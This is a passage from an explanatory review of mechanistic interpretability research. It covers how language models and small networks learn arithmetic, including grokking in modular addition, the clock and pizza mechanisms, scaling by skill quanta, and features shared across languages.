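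Weekday totals also came out 4 higher than they should if Monday is day 1, and the researchers can't explain why. They studied only one model. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a procedure learned from ordinary text can have a wide scope. It also shows a drawback of that scope. If the model counted around a circle of months, finding the month four months after November would be no harder than finding the one four months after January. Because it uses ordinary addition instead, it has to convert a total of 15 into March, and it often can't do such conversions.

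### One mechanism at different levels?

The 28 neurons fit both the account of Nikankin and colleagues and that of Kantamneni and Tegmark, though the researchers present these accounts as rivals. One neuron responds most when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This is a heuristic by itself, but it also pushes the total towards one position on the five-step circle. The combined pushes from all the neurons in its group point to the right remainder. The neurons therefore look like a collection of rules when measured singly and like a clock when their combined output is measured. In much the same way, Smolensky's circuit network obeyed Ohm's law without containing the law anywhere.

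The order of the layers may explain more of the disagreement. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 is in layer 24 of Llama3-8B, but in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative, the total is already available after layer 18. So the neuron may be reading a finished result and helping to turn it into the token "158", rather than helping with the subtraction. That would also explain how it can respond to the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same pattern in GPT-J, where later layers mostly read the helix for the sum. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on the subtraction neurons.

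If this account is right, the addition step has a shorter description as a procedure than as many rules. You could specify most of what the 28 neurons do by giving each one a period and a direction. The rules for producing the answer are harder to compress, because a model with a separate token for each number up to 1,000 has to map each total to the right token. Nikankin and colleagues also argue that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism. For instance, their rule that two equal numbers give 0 looks more like a memorised special case than a rotation around a circle.

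So the two accounts disagree less about what the neurons do than about whether to call it an algorithm. They still differ substantively on reliability, because an exact Clock would never make a mistake on numbers in its range, and these models do.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Some numerical tasks seem to depend on cruder rules. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The exact method is to convert both lengths to the same unit. On a logarithmic scale, you can also compare the numbers and the units separately and add up the results:

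log(110 / 1.2) + log(1 cm / 1 m) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The total is negative, so 1.2 m is longer. It is also close to zero, which means the lengths are nearly equal. The models did well when one quantity was much larger than the other but made many mistakes when the two were nearly equal.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths, the exact total explained 69% of the variation in its preferences. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. When the lengths differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the exact total explained only 2% and the cues 76%. The cues conflict in the example, because 110 is the larger number but a metre is the larger unit.

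Changing the model's internal representations of the two differences also shifted its answers as expected, and worked better than changing its representations of the converted lengths. But adding the two differences exactly would always give the right answer, so this experiment can't distinguish heuristics from an exact comparison, and the evidence for heuristics comes mainly from the near-ties.

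### Carrying in long sums

Long sums are a harder test of whether a model has a general procedure, because no model could memorise them. Wen, Zhu and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers in *The Shape of Addition* (2026). The model writes one digit per token, starting from the left. This order makes addition harder, because any digit may depend on a carry from the columns to its right.

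Take 123 + 392 + 136 = 651. The digits in the hundreds column add up to 5. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. The model should round this down to a carry of 1 and write 6. Wen and colleagues call 1.51 the carry potential, Φ. They suggest that the model estimates it with some random error ε:

carry = Φ + ε, rounded down

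They put the typical error at 0.05. If Φ is 1.51, the model will almost never get the carry wrong. If Φ is 0.97, an error of 0.03 is enough to produce a carry that shouldn't be there, which will happen about 27% of the time.

The mistakes fit this account well. Most wrong digits were off by one, and the errors were concentrated where the carry potential was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues used probes to read the column total and the carry from the model's activity. When they combined the probe's column total with the true carry, 96% of the digits were right, compared with 90.5% when they combined the true column total with the probe's carry. This means most of the model's errors come from the carry rather than from adding up the column.

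A single quantity, the distance to the next carry, predicts most of the model's mistakes. You wouldn't expect this from a large set of unrelated rules about particular numbers. The model seems to follow something like the general method for addition, but it estimates the carry instead of calculating it.

Mistakes in multiplication can follow a different pattern. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small models. For two-digit numbers, the carry account predicted Qwen3.5-2B's mistakes worse than assuming that they were equally common everywhere. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. You would expect this if the model represents odd and even separately from the exact digit and the exact digit is easier to lose, but Bolton and colleagues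 didn't look inside the model to check. They found a weaker version of the pattern in two other Qwen models and none in the Llama and Gemma models, so models of similar size may well multiply in different ways.

### From one-step arithmetic to proofs

Nikankin and colleagues thought that improving language models at mathematics might require fundamental changes to training and architecture, because the models had learned their heuristics early and kept reinforcing them. Two years later, AI was solving famous open problems. Bolton and colleagues mention results on several of Paul Erdős's conjectures and on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, but they also call language models "notoriously unreliable at arithmetic".

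Both things can be true because one-step arithmetic and written reasoning are different tasks. When the model answers in one step, it has a fixed number of layers to compute the result. When it writes out its reasoning, each token it produces becomes input for the next pass through all the layers. To subtract 68 from 226, it can write 226 − 60 = 166 and then 166 − 8 = 158, which replaces a hard step with two easier ones. In a long sum, it can work from right to left and write down each carry, so it never has to estimate a carry from columns it hasn't added yet.

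A model can also check its written steps by going back over them or using a calculator. It can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before. A procedure made of unreliable steps can therefore give reliable results if something catches the mistakes.

Nikankin and colleagues said only that fundamental changes might be necessary, and teaching models to reason at length was arguably a fundamental change in training, so they weren't simply wrong. But their finding gave no reason to expect that a model with such patchy arithmetic could get this far by writing out its steps.

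We can't tell from this success whether written reasoning rests on a few principles. The model still has to decide what to write next, and it might use a very large number of heuristics about which step tends to help in which kind of problem. The methods that worked for "226 − 68 =" are hard to apply here because, as Sasaki and colleagues point out, a model that reasons at length may spread the relevant information over many tokens, so it is much less clear where to look.

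## When does training produce one general procedure instead of many rules?

A language model learns arithmetic from text about almost everything, so it is hard to say why it ends up with one method rather than another. Researchers can study this more easily in small networks that learn a single task. The best-understood task is addition modulo n, in which you add two numbers, divide by n and keep the remainder. On a clock, n = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. There are only n² possible sums, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

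### A late jump to the right answers

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums for n = 113. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. This late jump from memorised answers to correct answers on unseen cases is called grokking.

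The network had learned to add by turning circles, as Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for language models. Circles suit this task because a full turn brings you back to 0, just as 113 does. The network uses several circles, each with its own frequency k, the number of times you go round the circle in counting from 0 to 113. It combines the positions of a and b into a position for a + b, and then scores each possible answer c:

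score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The right answer gets the highest possible value, 1, from every circle. The trained network relied on five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With frequency 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high lands only 1/113 of a turn from the right one and scores 0.998. But if all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is 8 too high scores only about 1.4.

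There is strong evidence that the network works this way. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a single frequency explained most of each neuron's activity, and replacing those neurons with the matching formula left the network's accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions worse, and removing everything except those five made them better.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked these frequencies during training and found that the rotation procedure developed gradually before the jump in accuracy. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Over the next 8,000, the procedure took shape, although accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. Accuracy jumped only when the network then lost its memorised answers, which had presumably been overriding the procedure.

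### Clocks and pizzas

A network has to multiply to rotate one number's position by another's angle, because cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Attention layers can do this because they multiply values by attention shares, and both depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the shares constant for all inputs and found that networks could still learn modular addition, using a different method. They called the original method the clock and the new one the pizza.

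On an ordinary clock face, the pizza method adds two numbers using the point halfway between them. The midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 7 and 11, which also add up to 6 on a clock, lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. Every pair that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on the line from 3 to 9, and each other total has its own line. Finding the right line takes only sums and absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily.

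This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which is on every line. The score from each circle therefore has an extra factor:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b) / n)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n)

The extra factor is 1 when a and b are equal and falls to 0 when they are opposite. In a pizza network trained with n = 59, one circle alone gave the right answer for 32.8% of sums, and three circles together did so for 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got every sum right. Like the café example, the pizza network combines several unreliable sources of evidence that make up for one another's gaps.

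Small changes to a network's width or attention could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks seemed to use both. Of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles, while others used lines or more complicated curves. If training produced such different methods even for this simple task, finding a common procedure in larger models seemed unlikely.

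### Adding with remainders

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks carry out versions of one procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you replace one large sum with several small ones.

Suppose you want 60 + 41 modulo 91. Since 91 = 7 × 13, you can work with the remainders on division by 7 and 13:

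1. On division by 7, 60 leaves 4 and 41 leaves 6. These add up to 10, which leaves 3.
2. On division by 13, 60 leaves 8 and 41 leaves 2. These add up to 10, which is less than 13, so the remainder is 10.
3. The numbers below 91 that leave 3 on division by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 87. Those that leave 10 on division by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88.
4. Only 10 is in both lists, so the answer is 10.

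Neither remainder is enough by itself. The remainder of 3 leaves 13 possible answers, and the remainder of 10 leaves seven.

A circle can represent a remainder. With n = 91 and frequency 13, each step from one number to the next is 13/91, or one-seventh, of a turn. The 91 numbers therefore land on seven points, and numbers at the same point leave the same remainder when divided by 7. A neuron that responds to one of these points supports the 13 answers at that point.

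The theorem needs factors such as 7 and 13, but 59 and 113 are prime, so networks use approximate groups. If the frequency were 12 instead of 13, each step would be slightly less than one-seventh of a turn, and the 91 numbers would spread out around the circle. A neuron could still respond to the numbers that land close together, most strongly to those in the middle. These groups overlap and have fuzzy edges, but combining enough of them still singles out one answer.

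McCracken and colleagues tested this account in networks with one to four layers, including clock and pizza designs. In many training set-ups, they could replace the neurons with simple combinations of waves without reducing accuracy. With n = 66, which has several factors, every type of network tended to learn frequencies that give exact remainder groups.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared hundreds of trained networks and found almost no difference between the clock and pizza designs. Even a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock began by adding the two positions together, as the pizza design does. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise naturally in these networks. Nanda and colleagues' main finding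 still holds, because the output depends on the position of a + b on several circles.

This is good evidence that the networks have much more in common than they seemed to. But the remainder procedure is a template that leaves many details open, so networks can match it more easily than they could match a particular program. The most useful test of the procedure is its prediction of how many circles a network needs.

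### Why a few circles are enough

Each new circle rules out a share of the remaining wrong answers, so the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of n. If each circle ruled out half of them, for example, seven circles would be enough for about a hundred possible answers and 20 for a million. McCracken and colleagues prove a more exact version for circles with randomly chosen frequencies. The right answer will probably win by a clear margin if the number of frequencies, m, satisfies:

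m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

Here ρ is the desired probability of success, and δ is the desired margin as a fraction of the highest possible score. For a 90% chance of a 10% margin, six frequencies are enough when n is 113, and 13 are enough when n is a million. The researchers trained networks on values of n that differed by orders of magnitude, and the number of frequencies the networks learned did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

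Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the input numbers are an exception that nobody has explained. They use every available frequency, about n/2. Adding a layer or a learned representation reduces the number to a handful.

The formula for a typical neuron makes it easier to see how this procedure relates to a bag of heuristics. Each neuron has a frequency f and two preferred numbers, s and t. Its connections have these strengths:

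from a: cos(2πf(a − s) / n)

from b: cos(2πf(b − t) / n)

to answer c: α · cos(2πf(c − s − t) / n)

The neuron is most active when a is near s and b is near t on its circle, and it then supports answers near s + t. It is a heuristic because it often supports wrong answers along with the right one. But all the neurons follow the same recipe, so these networks contain many rules that follow one principle. With 512 neurons and n = 113, a full list of the neurons' connections would contain more than 170,000 numbers, while the recipe needs only four per neuron, or about 2,000 in all.

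Similar solutions appear in quite different networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement as a consistent finding across studies of modular addition, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of procedure in a network that reads its input one step at a time. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), Kim, Park and colleagues trained an image generator on sums modulo 23, using pictures of the letters A to W to represent the numbers. It also memorised first, then grokked, and combined the numbers using the same trigonometric identities.

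A network can also reuse the procedure in a larger task. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", modulo 59. It first learned to add plain numbers, and later learned to look up the value of a letter and send it to the same adding circuit. When run by itself, that circuit got 99.94% of all sums right. The network needed to see about a quarter of the possible pairs of numbers before it could add the others. The researchers examined the mechanism in detail in only one trained network.

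### Why training might prefer the general solution

A table of memorised answers fits the training sums just as well as the rotation procedure does, so something other than accuracy must favour the procedure. In most of these experiments, it seems to be weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training reduces as:

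L = prediction error + (α/2) · Σ w²

The sum runs over all the network's weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Even after a network gets every training answer right, it can reduce its prediction error further by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights. The penalty therefore favours circuits that produce high scores for the right answers with small weights. Varma and colleagues call such circuits efficient.

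Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store every new example. A general procedure already covers the new examples, so it needs no extra resources. Suppose memorising uses 1 unit of the network's resources per sum, and the rotation procedure uses 1,000 units however many sums there are. Memorising is then more efficient below 1,000 sums, and the procedure is more efficient above that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. The jump comes late because the general procedure is also slower to learn. If the network learned both equally fast, it would get unseen sums right from early on.

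One of the theory's surprising predictions was that a network should lose the general procedure if you take away enough of its training examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks until they could do every sum modulo 113, then continued training them on only some of the sums. Below a certain number of sums, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on the sums left out fell almost to zero, even though nothing in the smaller training set contradicted the procedure. As predicted, this threshold did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

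Near the threshold, the two solutions should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture. The researchers trained 200 networks slightly above their estimate of the threshold, using between 1,500 and 2,050 sums (about 12–16% of the total). At least six of the networks jumped to only partial accuracy on unseen sums and stayed there. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before getting everything right.

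These successful predictions make efficiency the best-supported explanation of grokking here, but it is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or a similar pressure, but other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, usually after much longer training. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, itself also tends toward efficient solutions, though less strongly than weight decay does.

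The theory also assumes only two kinds of solution. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how fast a network learns them. A rule that covers a few hundred cases may need much smaller weights than memorising each case, so a penalty on weights could leave a network with many rules of intermediate scope. This may be why language models seem to have one fairly general circuit for adding and many narrower rules for producing the answer.

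### How much variety does a network need?

Whether training produces a general procedure depends on the number of different tasks in the training data as well as the number of examples. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this with transformers that had to work out a rule from examples in their input. Each task had a hidden list of eight weights, w. The transformer received up to 16 examples of inputs x and answers y = w·x plus noise, and had to predict each answer from the examples before it. The researchers trained it on a fixed set of M tasks, then tested it on new ones.

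One way to do this is to remember the M training tasks and average their weights, counting each task more the better it fits the examples so far:

w = Σᵢ e^(−Eᵢ/2σ²) wᵢ / Σⱼ e^(−Eⱼ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on those examples, and σ² is the noise variance. The other way is ridge regression, which Parpart and colleagues used to connect heuristics with Bayesian inference. When its penalty strength θ is set to σ², ridge regression is the best method for tasks drawn from the full range of possibilities.

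Suppose each task has a single weight. The training tasks had weights of 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has a weight of 5. The network sees one example, in which x is 1 and y is 5. A weight of 3 fits this much better than a weight of 1, so the memorising method estimates almost exactly 3, and more examples won't help. Ridge regression estimates 5 / (1 + 0.25) = 4, then 10 / 2.25 ≈ 4.4 after a second identical example, and it keeps getting closer to 5 as more arrive.

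With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose, their behaviour became more like ridge regression. The clearest threshold was between roughly 16,000 and 33,000 tasks (2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵). Extra training on the same tasks made the network more like the memorising method below this threshold, but above it, extra training made the network more like ridge regression and better at tasks it had never seen.

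This is surprising because the memorising method is always the best one for the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues point out that the networks learned to solve new tasks only by falling short of the best possible training score. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, while more layers or wider representations raised it. In a smaller model, the threshold was only about 2,900 tasks. A network with more capacity can apparently keep memorising up to a higher number of tasks, which fits the suspicion that Othello-GPT had capacity for more special cases than it needed.

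### Trading fit against complexity

A network can also learn a general method and then lose it, even if its training data stays the same. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between how well a method fits the training data and how complex it is. They treat the network's behaviour as a weighted average of a memorising method and a general one. In simplified form, the weights depend on:

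ln(odds of memorising) = t · ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much better the memorising method predicts the training tasks, ΔK is how much more complex it is, and t grows with the amount of training. Early on, t is small, so complexity matters most and training favours the simpler, general method. Later, t is large enough that even a slight advantage in fit can outweigh the memorising method's extra complexity.

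For example, suppose ΔL is 0.01 and ΔK is 50. The network switches to memorising when t reaches 50 / 0.01 = 5,000. Doubling the number of training tasks doubles the extra complexity to 100 and halves the advantage in fit to 0.005, so the switch comes at 100 / 0.005 = 20,000, four times as late. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the time before a network switches grows faster than the number of tasks, and confirmed this in experiments.

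Their full formula, which has three adjustable constants, predicted the outputs of transformers almost perfectly throughout training without using any information about their weights. The experiments covered regression, classification and guessing the contents of urns. Their account also helps explain why the general method comes first here and the memorising one later, the reverse of the order in grokking. In modular addition, both solutions fit the training sums perfectly, so the network switches to the more efficient one once it has had time to learn it. Here the memorising method fits the training data better, so the network can end up using it even though it is more complex. But like the efficiency theory, this account compares only two methods, and in each experiment the researchers knew in advance what the general one was.

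### Does gradient descent prefer quick fixes?

Some people expect gradient descent to produce mostly narrow rules, unlike evolution, which produced the flexible human brain. Evolution keeps random changes that help over a whole lifetime, so an ability that helps a little in many situations can spread. Gradient descent strengthens whatever reduces error on the current training examples, including a special rule for a few cases, even if a general method would eventually work better.

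Grokking shows that training can overcome this bias. Nanda and colleagues' network developed a general procedure over thousands of passes through the training data, after it had already memorised every training answer. Each update also combines the effects of many examples, so a part of the network that helps with all of them is consistently strengthened. Evolution is a doubtful contrast, since most of the species it has produced are much more specialised than humans.

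But modular addition is an unusually easy case, because the whole procedure fits in one layer and a partly built version can already be useful. The argument is more convincing for general methods that help only once many parts work together, because narrow rules could remove most of the error before the general method develops.

### Good directions from a bad map

A network can predict well without learning the structure behind its data. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi journeys in New York, giving them the start, destination and turns of each journey, but no map. On new journeys, the models almost always suggested turns that a driver could make.

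The researchers then checked whether the models had learned a consistent street map. If two routes bring you to the same junction on the way to the same destination, the same onward routes are open to you. Models trained on efficient routes often treated two such cases as different. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by one model's directions, it included streets that couldn't exist, some of which passed over other streets. Forcing a model to detour at 1% of turns reduced its share of valid journeys from nearly all to about two-thirds.

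However, a model trained on random routes through the city handled detours much better and learned a more accurate map. This fits Raventós and colleagues' finding about variety. Drivers taking efficient routes rarely make odd turns, so a model can predict their journeys without learning where those turns lead. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate prediction can coexist with a poor map, but only weak evidence that transformers can't learn a good one.

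### Predicting orbits without gravity

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with physics. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravity:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers gave the model some extra training in predicting the forces on planets, which should have been easy if it already used something like this law, but it did poorly. When they searched for a simple formula that matched its predicted forces, they got one that made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. They concluded that the model had learned heuristics for particular cases instead of a general law.

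The model may not have needed forces to predict the orbits. A planet orbiting a single star follows an ellipse, as Kepler worked out before Newton was born, so a model given enough of the path can predict the rest by fitting a curve. Fitting a curve is still a general method, though it doesn't use Newton's laws.

In 2026, Ziming Liu, one of the researchers behind the pizza method, and colleagues tested this idea. They had transformers predict positions as continuous numbers instead of choosing from a list of small intervals, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. With these changes, the models learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also limited the models to the most recent positions, which are too few to fit an ellipse, the models learned to represent the forces instead.

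So the same kind of network can learn Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on how much of the past it can use. This weakens the claim that transformers can't learn laws by learning to predict. But Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's law when they chose these restrictions, and someone studying a system with unknown laws would have to guess which restrictions to impose.

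## How much of what is learned serves many situations?

A network trained on a single task can learn one general method or memorise many separate cases. A language model learns from text about almost everything, so it probably needs to do both. It can use a rule about commas on every page, but it may need the name of a village's mayor only once in a billion words. How much of its success comes from widely used skills, and how much from rarely used facts?

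### A model of common and rare skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a procedure such as addition, or some other basic skill, and a network has either learned it or not. Networks learn the most frequently used skills first. Use falls off as a power law, so the probability that a prediction needs the k-th skill on the list is:

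pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α sets how quickly use declines. If α is 0.5, a model uses the fourth skill an eighth as often as the first, and the hundredth a thousandth as often.

Suppose each prediction needs just one skill, and lacking that skill always adds the same amount to the loss. A model that has learned the first n skills then does badly only on predictions that need a later one. To find how common these are, you add up the remaining probabilities, which an integral approximates well:

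excess loss ∝ Σ k^(−(α+1)) for all k > n ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α) / α

The excess loss, which is the loss above the lowest level any model could reach, is proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of skills learned. With α = 0.5, learning 100 times as many skills multiplies the excess loss by 100^(−0.5), or 1/10.

This would explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, even though some abilities appear suddenly. Each skill arrives all at once, but there are so many skills that the jumps average out. It would also explain why extra text brings diminishing returns. A network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, so it needs more text to learn rarer skills. If α is 0.5, 100 times as much text lets the network learn only about 22 times as many skills, which cuts the excess loss by a factor of 4.6.

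Adding up the same probabilities from the top of the list gives the share of predictions that the most common skills cover:

| α | Top 100 skills | Top million skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 0.34 | 83% | 99% |
| 0.083 | 35% | 70% |

The answer depends heavily on α, and researchers disagree about its value. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind got about 0.34 for other models, after allowing for the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. If α is 0.34, the hundred most common skills account for most predictions, but if it is 0.083, 30% of predictions depend on skills outside the most common million.

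### How well does the model fit?

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. They made some tasks much more common than others, following a power law. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. Since the researchers had built separate skills and a power law into the data, this result shows only that the explanation can work.

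"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" grouped 10,000 tokens of real text that the smallest Pythia model predicted well. Tokens went in the same group if training on them would change the model's weights in similar ways, which suggests that the model uses the same parts to predict them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. If α is 0.083, the sizes of the groups should fall off with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24.

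That is a weak test, because Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more. When they tried it on the artificial tasks, where the true exponent was −1.4, they got about −1.1. They also found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, not just one. Either most predictions draw on several skills, like the cues in the café example, or networks learn gradually and the separate skills don't exist.

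Later work has kept the basic picture but revised parts of it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel rather than one at a time. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to explain why a bigger network helps less when there isn't enough new training text: both size and text limit the number of skills the network can learn.

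### Narrow skills made of broad ones

Many skills depend on others, though the original model treats them as independent. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks to tell whether 16 digits hidden in a longer string contained an odd number of 1s. When they trained 40 networks on this task alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. They trained another 40 on a mixture that also included four easier tasks, each covering four of the 16 digits, and 27 of those networks learned the hard task.

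So a skill that a network rarely needs may consist mostly of parts that it often needs. The share of predictions that depend on rare skills is therefore a poor measure of how much narrow machinery a network contains. The task is contrived, though, and the researchers point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from all kinds of text before they can drive.

Language models also seem to learn parts before wholes. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks combined others, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals. The models mostly learned combined tasks after their components, and different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic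 late. The order was consistent only when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed accuracy, rather than a fraction of its own best score.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add difficulty as a factor in the original account. In their version, a network next learns the skill with the highest ratio of demand to difficulty, and difficulty depends on what the network already knows. Computing x⁸ is hard to learn directly but easy for a network that can already square numbers, because it only has to square three times.

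The same ratio can favour shortcuts. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks in which one task was a component of the other. When the two were almost equally common, the networks learned the component first and could build on it. When the larger task was five times as common, most networks learned it first, apparently by a shortcut that didn't use the component. The tasks themselves were the same in both cases, so how much a network reuses can depend on how often each task appears. So far they have tested their theory only on artificial tasks and on turning digits into number words, not on ordinary text.

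### Concepts shared between languages

Researchers can also look directly for parts of a model that are widely used. If a language model has a general concept of smallness, it should use the same feature for "small" in English, "petit" in French and the corresponding word in Chinese. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, found some features that are specific to one language and others that work in many.

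When Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, it used the same features for smallness and for opposites, and these activated a shared feature for largeness. Separate features for the language of the question then helped turn this into "large", "grand" or the Chinese word. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from another language, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

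*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that features shared across languages form even in models trained without English or any other dominant language. The sharing is therefore unlikely to come only from models learning English best and translating everything into it. This is good evidence that networks learn some concepts once and reuse them, at least when different languages express the same thing.

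Other parts of Haiku are more mixed. Lindsey and colleagues described to it a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for these signs activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the description didn't mention. Those features then supported asking about disturbed vision. In a more complicated case, the model appeared to use many heuristics in parallel, some more medically sound than others.

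The same study suggests how a broad feature can develop from narrow ones. Haiku has separate features for particular dangers, such as secret ways into a computer system, and these feed into features that respond to many kinds of harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the model learns about the particular dangers from ordinary text, and that later training as an assistant connects them to a general response.

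### A copying rule for any text

The induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns, is probably the best-known mechanism used in many situations. Suppose a story mentions "Dr Okafor" once and later reaches "Dr" again. An attention head in an early layer has already added information about the previous token to each token's list of numbers. The induction head uses this to find the token that followed "Dr" last time, and raises the probability of "Okafor".

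The rule that induction heads follow works for any tokens, even random sequences the model has never seen. In a paper on Anthropic's research site, Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) proposed that these heads are the main reason language models can learn from examples in their input. The heads form during a short period early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Switching off the heads greatly weakened this ability in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly that the heads form at the same time as the ability improves.

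In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found that another kind of attention head matters more than induction heads when a model infers a task from a few examples. These heads represent the task, such as "give the opposite", and many of them begin as induction heads during training. So a model may first learn a simple copying rule and later develop a more abstract mechanism from it.

### Do experts specialise by subject?

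Mixture-of-experts models seem to make scope easier to measure, because you can count how often the gate selects each expert. If the experts specialise by subject, questions about law and chemistry should go to different ones. Studies from 2025 mostly found that single experts respond to several unrelated things and that the gate's routing matches human categories only weakly.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for what they call standing committees, groups of experts that a model uses in nearly every subject. They gave three models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, sorted into nine areas. In the layers they describe in detail, two to five of each layer's 64 or 128 experts received between 30% and 70% of the gate's total weight in areas as different as mathematics and law. The designers of one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, had added two always-active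 experts so that the others could specialise, but a committee still formed among the others.

The committees seem to handle mainly words like "which", "suppose" and "the", while technical terms go to a wider range of experts. Removing the committee in a single early layer cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on the questions from 39% to 12%. Removing only the one in a late layer cut it to 3%, largely because the model often gave no answer at all.

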